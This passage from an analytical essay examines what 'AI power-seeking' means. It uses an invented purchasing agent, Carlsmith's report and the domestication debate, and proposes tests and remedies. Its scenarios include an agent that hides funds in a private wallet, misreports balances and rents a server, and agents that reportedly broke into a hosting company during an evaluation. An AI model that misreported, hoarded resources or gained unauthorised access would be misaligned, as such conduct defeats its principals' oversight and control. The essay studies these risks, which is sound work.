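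So the result depends mostly on why the owner prefers one kind of conduct. She has a good reason to reinvest in service if customers pay for it, as patients might pay for a medical assistant, but little reason if the beneficiaries pay nothing, as with cleaner air. Lo and Zhao's "service to humans" covers both cases, though only the first brings the firm revenue.

### When the people who choose gain from harm

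A firm may also have a reason to prefer conduct that harms people. The invented company would profit from a purchasing agent that cheated suppliers, and the company itself would decide whether to restore that agent after a failure. It could identify the more profitable agent very accurately, since its own accounts show which one earns more.

Lo and Zhao never let s fall below 0.5, so the people in their model may be careless but never prefer harmful conduct. We can relax this. Suppose that some of the people who choose are careful and pick serving instances 90 per cent of the time, while the others profit from harm and pick self-directed instances 90 per cent of the time. If q is the proportion of choices made by people who profit from harm, overall accuracy is

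s = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

This falls to the minimum of 0.74 when q is about 0.2. People who want harmful conduct therefore need to make only about a fifth of the choices to remove all selection for service, whereas careless people would have to make about two-fifths. Better evaluation can even do harm here, because it also helps people who want harmful conduct to find it. Brennan and colleagues similarly argue that a badly designed training environment can teach agents bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct.

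Cowen said he would not hire ruthless employees, which is a fair reply to the claim that all buyers want ruthless agents. But he added that it depends on the context, and a buyer may still want an agent that is ruthless only to outsiders, like a guard dog.

Bashir and colleagues also found that unsafe systems can stay in wide use. In their game, this outcome is stable if an unsafe system still leaves its user better off than having none and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. They count only the user's own gains and losses. If the whole loss fell on other people, the user would have even less reason to give up the system.

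The contracts that Cowen suggested don't solve this problem by themselves. They can make an agent work well for whoever pays it, but the suppliers are not parties to the contract between the company and its agent. Fines or damages can make the company pay for the suppliers' losses. If cheating earns the company 3,000 dollars and a court detects one case in four, the penalty must exceed 12,000 dollars for the honest agent to be more profitable to copy.

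## Decide whether "AI power-seeking" describes what was selected

A fine for cheating suppliers works on the invented company because the company wanted the cheap stock and kept the savings. It would work less well if agent K had cheated for purposes the company didn't share. Both cases could be called "AI power-seeking", so anyone who wants to stop the conduct needs to use the phrase more narrowly.

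### What counts as power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" that its designers did not intend and that result from problems with the system's objectives.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system that runs the electrical grid for two towns sends electricity to only one of them in certain storms. This is harmful, but it falls outside the definition of power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it also hacked into extra computers to improve its plans, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it. The cause of a failure matters too. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price lacks skill, though nothing is wrong with its objective. Carlsmith compares that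 kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned conduct to an employee stealing from the company.

He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. The 8,000 dollars K had saved gave it the option of buying at the clearance sale. On this view almost any useful resource is a form of power, so stolen money differs from an ordinary budget in whether anyone intended the agent to have it.

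Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems with faulty objectives to seek power by default, because money, computing and influence help with nearly any objective, a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. He limits this claim to systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. A simpler version appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. Nobody rewarded the players for touching the blocks and ramps, but both teams learned to take control of them because this helped them win. Carlsmith also mentions that a system could come to value power for itself if holding power went along with good performance in training.

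Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe the problem as what advanced systems would do in pursuit of their goals. Neither account depends on competition between firms. Carlsmith even expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe. Evidence that competition has spread an AI system is therefore not by itself evidence that the system seeks power. A system could also seek power without competition having favoured it.

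Carlsmith refers to what designers intend, but in commerce the developer that trains a model is rarely the principal it works for. The company that employs K may want something the developer never considered. The principal's wishes matter most here because the proceeds belong to the principal. For this dispute, an AI system counts as seeking power for itself if its aims lead it to try to gain or keep control against its principal's wishes.

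### Four descriptions of one outcome

Suppose that after five years K spends 50 million dollars a year, holds a large reserve, and has signed contracts that stop competitors from buying a scarce valve. Four descriptions could fit these facts.

| Description | What the AI system tends to do | Who controls the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system seeks power for itself | Gain or keep control even when its principal objects | The system or its lineage, if it succeeds |
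| The AI system gathers power for its principal | Gather more than the task needs, and give it up on request | The principal |
| The principal seeks power by means of the AI system | Follow orders, including an order to gather nothing | The principal |
| Power shifts though nobody seeks it | Do its assigned work, with no special tendency to gather | The principal on paper, though it may intervene less and less |

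Power-seeking is a disposition, whereas having power means controlling resources. An agent that tries to hide money and fails has sought power without gaining any. Bank records can show who controls the money, but they show little about what the agent would have done if somebody had asked for it.

In two of the descriptions, the company keeps control of everything, and the difference is where the ambition came from. The company might have asked K only to keep the shelves full, and K might have tied up the supply of valves because of a habit it learned in training. Or the purchasing director might have ordered K to shut competitors out. K's contracts would have the same terms in both cases.

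In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a chief executive continues delegating to an AI assistant to keep up with rivals, until the job is "largely nominal". The executive never wanted this shift, and the AI system need not have sought it. But the executive might also ask the assistant to exploit security flaws in a competitor's computers. That would be a person using an AI system to seek power, so a single history can need more than one description.

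### Tests that tell the descriptions apart

The easiest test is to change the principal's instructions. The company could tell K to hold no more than $10,000 in reserve and to let the exclusive contracts lapse. If K complies fully, the company can find out who wrote the old instructions and ask what that person wanted. If the reserve disappears but K begins making unusually large advance payments to suppliers, K is following the new instructions literally while still setting money aside.

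Three further tests involve ordering K to return what it has gathered, replacing the model, and replacing the owner. Each description predicts a different pattern of results across these tests.

| Description | Resources come back on request | The firm's conduct under a new model | The model's conduct under a new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system for itself | No, or only in part | Stops | Continues |
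| AI system for its principal | Yes | Stops | Continues |
| Principal by means of the AI system | Yes | Continues | Stops |
| Nobody seeks it | Yes | Continues | Continues |

If the gathering ends when the company changes models, the old model was contributing something the new one lacks. If it ends when the owner changes, the previous owner was the source. If it continues after both changes, it probably comes from something the two owners and the two models share, such as competitors who would take the valves if K didn't.

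These patterns are clear only if the tester changes one thing at a time. A new model has to run on the old instructions, because otherwise a line such as "keep the remainder" could account for the difference. It should also come from another developer, since a successor to the old model may have inherited the disposition. The system being tested may also consist of several models. Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive in which one model proposes plans, another predicts earnings, and another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. The combination aims at the company's profit even though no single part does. Replacing one part might change very little, so the tester would have to replace the whole arrangement.

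Tests with small stakes can also mislead. Carlsmith observes that most people don't want to devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, yet would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An agent that returns 8,000 dollars while finance is watching may simply not have had an easy chance at a large gain. A better test would use larger sums and include occasions when K appears able to keep the money without anyone noticing. Even then, the company would learn only about situations resembling the ones it tried. Carlsmith distinguishes systems that never engage in misaligned power-seeking in any physically possible situation from systems that avoid it in the situations they actually meet, and no finite set of tests can show that a system is of the first kind.

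Refusing an order isn't necessarily a sign of power-seeking. If the director tells K to bribe a safety inspector, K should refuse, and refusing gives it no control over anything. An agent that won't return money may also be collecting it for someone else, such as its developer or a hacker who altered its instructions. Tracing the payments would show who receives them.

### Agent K under three sets of facts

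In each of these invented cases, K runs the most profitable warehouse and its account holds 400,000 dollars that no order requires.

The purchasing director wrote K's instructions, which tell it to save until the company can buy the region's entire stock of valves. When finance asks for the money, K returns all of it the same day. The company tries a different developer's model with the same instructions, and that model saves too. A new owner then dismisses the director, deletes the instruction and brings K back, and K saves nothing. In this case the company sought power through K, because the ambition came from its director and almost any competent agent could have carried out the instructions.

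Now suppose the instructions mention only keeping the shelves full. K still builds up a reserve, returns the $400,000 on request, and starts saving again the following month. A different model with the same instructions saves nothing. K also saves for a new owner who loses money on idle cash. K is disposed to gather resources for whoever uses it. This could count as a mild case of misaligned power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition, but he accepts that some cases are not especially worrying, such as a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still accepts human instruction.

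In the last version, finance asks for the 400,000 dollars and K sends 310,000, reporting that the account is now empty. Auditors find the other 90,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet to which only K has the key, along with payments from that wallet for a rented server. They still need to rule out a mistake. If K were simply careless, its reports should overstate the balance about as often as they understate it. The auditors check 20 earlier reports and find that 19 were too low. The probability of at least 19 low reports, if each direction were equally likely, is

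(20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.00002

or about one in 50,000. A consistent bookkeeping fault, such as counting delivery fees twice, could also make nearly every report too low, but it wouldn't rent a server. The money then stops disappearing when the company changes models, and starts disappearing from the accounts of the next firm that hires K. Here K has acquired resources on its own account, and "AI power-seeking" is the right name for it.

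The company would have copied K in all three cases, because K's warehouse earned the most.

### Whether a bred trait can be selfish

The biologists and philosophers who disagree about evolving AI have a similar dispute over the word "selfish". Boudry considers the word redundant and misleading when applied to traits that people have bred. Poodles are fluffy because people like fluffy dogs. Saying that poodle genes "manipulate" a human fondness for cuteness adds nothing to this explanation and draws attention away from the breeders. He says the same about AI systems that a platform or a criminal has shaped to make a profit or carry out attacks.

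In a passage that Boudry quotes from their original paper, Müller and colleagues ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound. Boudry answers that if AI systems manipulate people only in this sense, the danger is an extension of familiar worries about addiction, and the purposes behind it still belong to human adversaries.

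Neither side develops the difference between sugar beet and cannabis. A farmer who no longer wants sugary beet can sow something else next spring, but some heavy users of strong cannabis find it hard to stop even when they want to. A trait that people selected has weakened those users' ability to choose differently. GPT-4o's flattery was closer to the cannabis, since users who had grown attached to the model pressed OpenAI to bring it back. A poodle's coat has no comparable effect on the people who select it, so the poodle is too comforting a comparison for traits that do. "Selfish" is still a poor word for such traits, because a cannabis plant does nothing to keep a user who decides to quit. If anyone has power over that user, it is whoever sells the cannabis.

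Researchers who study real domestication haven't settled the vocabulary either. *Unravelling domestication* warns that the active phrase "ancient people domesticated mice" biases how scholars interpret the evidence. Spengler and colleagues, whose work it introduces, prefer to say that mice evolved domestication traits. Their definition includes every organism whose evolution humanity has significantly altered, including cats, rats and body lice. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* lists as open questions whether one organism must control the other and whether the definition should include ownership. Purugganan proposes a narrower definition, in which one organism protects, supplies and controls another, then eats it or extracts resources from it. This definition covers certain ants that farm fungi.

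People altered the evolution of body lice, although nobody wanted the lice, so human influence on a trait doesn't guarantee that human aims explain it. Boudry's case for dropping "selfish" is strong for fluffy poodles, because people wanted the trait itself, but weaker for K's thrift, which the company spread without noticing.

### Goals, interests and what counts as seeking

In a later essay, Boudry objects to the verb "seek" as well. He thinks people use the word "goal" for two things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and go together with a sense of self and an urge to survive. A computer program has narrow targets that somebody assigned, and it sits idle when nobody asks it for anything. In his view, people who forecast AI domination start with assigned goals and then treat them as if they were evolved drives.

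Boudry makes a similar point about deception. In biology, a deceiver gains something at its victim's expense. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but if the markings work, the genes for them spread. He says a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives people.

That may be true of a single conversation, but it isn't always true of a lineage. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users liked its answers, and in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, prompts were copied according to how much their agents earned. If false claims help an agent sell, and the company copies its best seller, the agent's propagation does depend on its false claims. Boudry could reply that the company does the copying and would stop if it objected. That is a good answer to who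 controls reproduction, but it doesn't remove the feedback he thought was missing.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, defend the ordinary use of such words. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that engineers at leading AI companies talk about models' motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Boudry replies that they have overlooked whether any single system has drives coherent enough to make it one agent, a question raised by Séb Krier of Google. But "seeks" can be useful before anyone answers that question. If we say that K seeks control of the money, we predict that K will try another route when the company blocks one. The tests above check that prediction without settling whether K wants anything.

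### When the label misleads and when it fits

If K would hand everything back, calling its conduct AI power-seeking would mislead investigators. They would search K's weights for a defect while the director who wrote the instructions ordered another agent. The phrase would also suit a company that hoped to blame its software for a plan it had approved. Like calling a guard dog "dominant", it leaves out the most informative fact, which is whom K serves.

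The label fits when the disposition persists against the principal's wishes, however it arose. Müller and colleagues make this point about deception, which they say gives AI systems leverage over people "whether evolved or emerging from training". Carlsmith responds similarly to the objection that humans seek power only because evolution favoured it. He argues that power helps with almost any objective, so it could be useful to a planning system whatever the system's history. He also takes seriously the best version of the objection, that developers may find power-seeking fairly easy to prevent if they actively train against it, as evolution never did.

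An animal's disposition doesn't always match the selection it is currently under. People have bred cattle and sheep for docility over thousands of years, yet *The Selfish Machine* notes that the animals still kick when distressed and that dogs still resist going to the vet. Tameness can also persist after people stop controlling an animal's breeding. One reader replied to Boudry that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because human breeding limited what their descendants could become. Human control over an AI system's reproduction is therefore a reason to expect the system to be tame, but whether it is tame has to be judged from its conduct.

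In a computer experiment that Carlsmith cites, Ackley and Littman let artificial agents evolve in a world where trees offered shelter from predators. Selection rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced agents so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Similarly, a company that selects for revenue could end up with an agent attached to large balances, whether or not those balances bring in revenue.

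The label is harder to apply to a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay called this functional self-preservation. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. They did gain unauthorised access, which is on Carlsmith's list of concrete examples of power-seeking. But the access didn't benefit OpenAI, so they weren't gathering power for their principal in any useful sense, and if METR is right, it was a means to a narrow end, like the blocks and ramps in hide-and-seek. This doesn't show whether the agents would have fought to keep the access after learning what they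 wanted. To find out, someone would have to order them to give it up.

### When obedient AI concentrates human power

An AI system can pass every test of loyalty and still help someone seize power. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even rival states have no use for AI systems that might turn on their makers. A government may still want robots that kill whomever it names. The argument gives us equally good reason to doubt that an arms race would deliberately produce disloyal machines and to expect that it would produce loyal ones.

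Carlsmith deliberately leaves this danger out of his definition. He grants that designers may have bad intentions and treats getting AI systems to behave as intended as a narrower problem than making AI go well. In one of his examples, Bob cares only about making as many paper clips as possible and builds Fred, an AI system with the same aim. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to make paper clips, regardless of how this affects everyone else.

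Obedience matters so much here because people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If AI systems do most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, the chance is

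0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Real soldiers watch one another and often follow the majority instead of deciding independently, so the true difference could be much smaller. But replacing people with obedient systems still clearly helps the plotters, because it leaves fewer people who might refuse.

The evidence that selection makes AI systems submissive is therefore not entirely reassuring. Heylighen doubts that AI systems will want to dominate people, but worries that sycophantic systems will confirm users' unrealistic beliefs and make their thinking more extreme. Sycophancy combined with control of a police force or an army would be worse than either problem alone, because a ruler whose human advisers once contradicted him would have a staff that both agreed with and obeyed him.

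A business could do something similar on a smaller scale. An owner with thousands of obedient agents could have them buy up a scarce input, flood regulators with objections and hire away a competitor's engineers, without having to persuade any managers. The agents would return everything on request, and an inspector who examined only the AI systems would find nothing wrong.

Developers can train models to refuse orders that break the law, which would restore some of the resistance that reluctant employees used to provide. But each developer then decides what all its customers' agents will refuse to do. If a few developers supply most agents, this protection against powerful customers gives those developers considerable power.

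### How the description changes the remedy

If K is keeping money for itself, the company should take K out of service, recover the wallet and have the developer retrain the model. Carlsmith says developers can try to give a system objectives that don't lead it to seek power in a given range of situations, and can keep it out of situations beyond that range. The company could do the second by denying K access to cryptocurrency and rented servers. Fining the company would help only indirectly, by giving it a reason to audit K more carefully.

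Retraining also works on an agent that saves too much on its principal's behalf, but a charge for idle cash may be cheaper. If the charge exceeded what the reserve earns, it would also remove the reason to copy the habit.

Retraining does not stop an ambitious owner, who can write another prompt or rent another model. The remedies for that are ones societies already use against powerful people and firms, such as competition law, limits on what one owner may hold, and rules requiring several people to approve a major decision. A cap on the company's share of the valve supply would bind the company whether it bought through K, another agent or human staff, but it would not affect the 90,000 dollars in K's wallet.

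A shift that nobody seeks is harder to reverse, because a firm that takes decisions back from its AI systems may lose business to its competitors. Governments would have to change what all the firms are paid for. For instance, they could award contracts only to firms whose managers can explain and overrule their AI agents' decisions, so that firms no longer lose customers by keeping people in charge.

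In the abstract of their paper, which The Living Library reposted, Müller and his co-authors propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. Changing the pressures could discourage habits bred by selection and unwanted shifts of control. Controls on replication would help against agents that copy themselves without permission.

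Neither measure restrains an owner who has permission to copy and whose agents do as they are told. Strict central control over copying could strengthen that owner, because whoever held the control would decide who else could have such agents. If the main danger is AI systems that keep power for themselves, a government should want a few accountable people to control which systems get copied. It should also worry about how few people have that control, and who can remove them, if the main danger is people who gain power through obedient systems.
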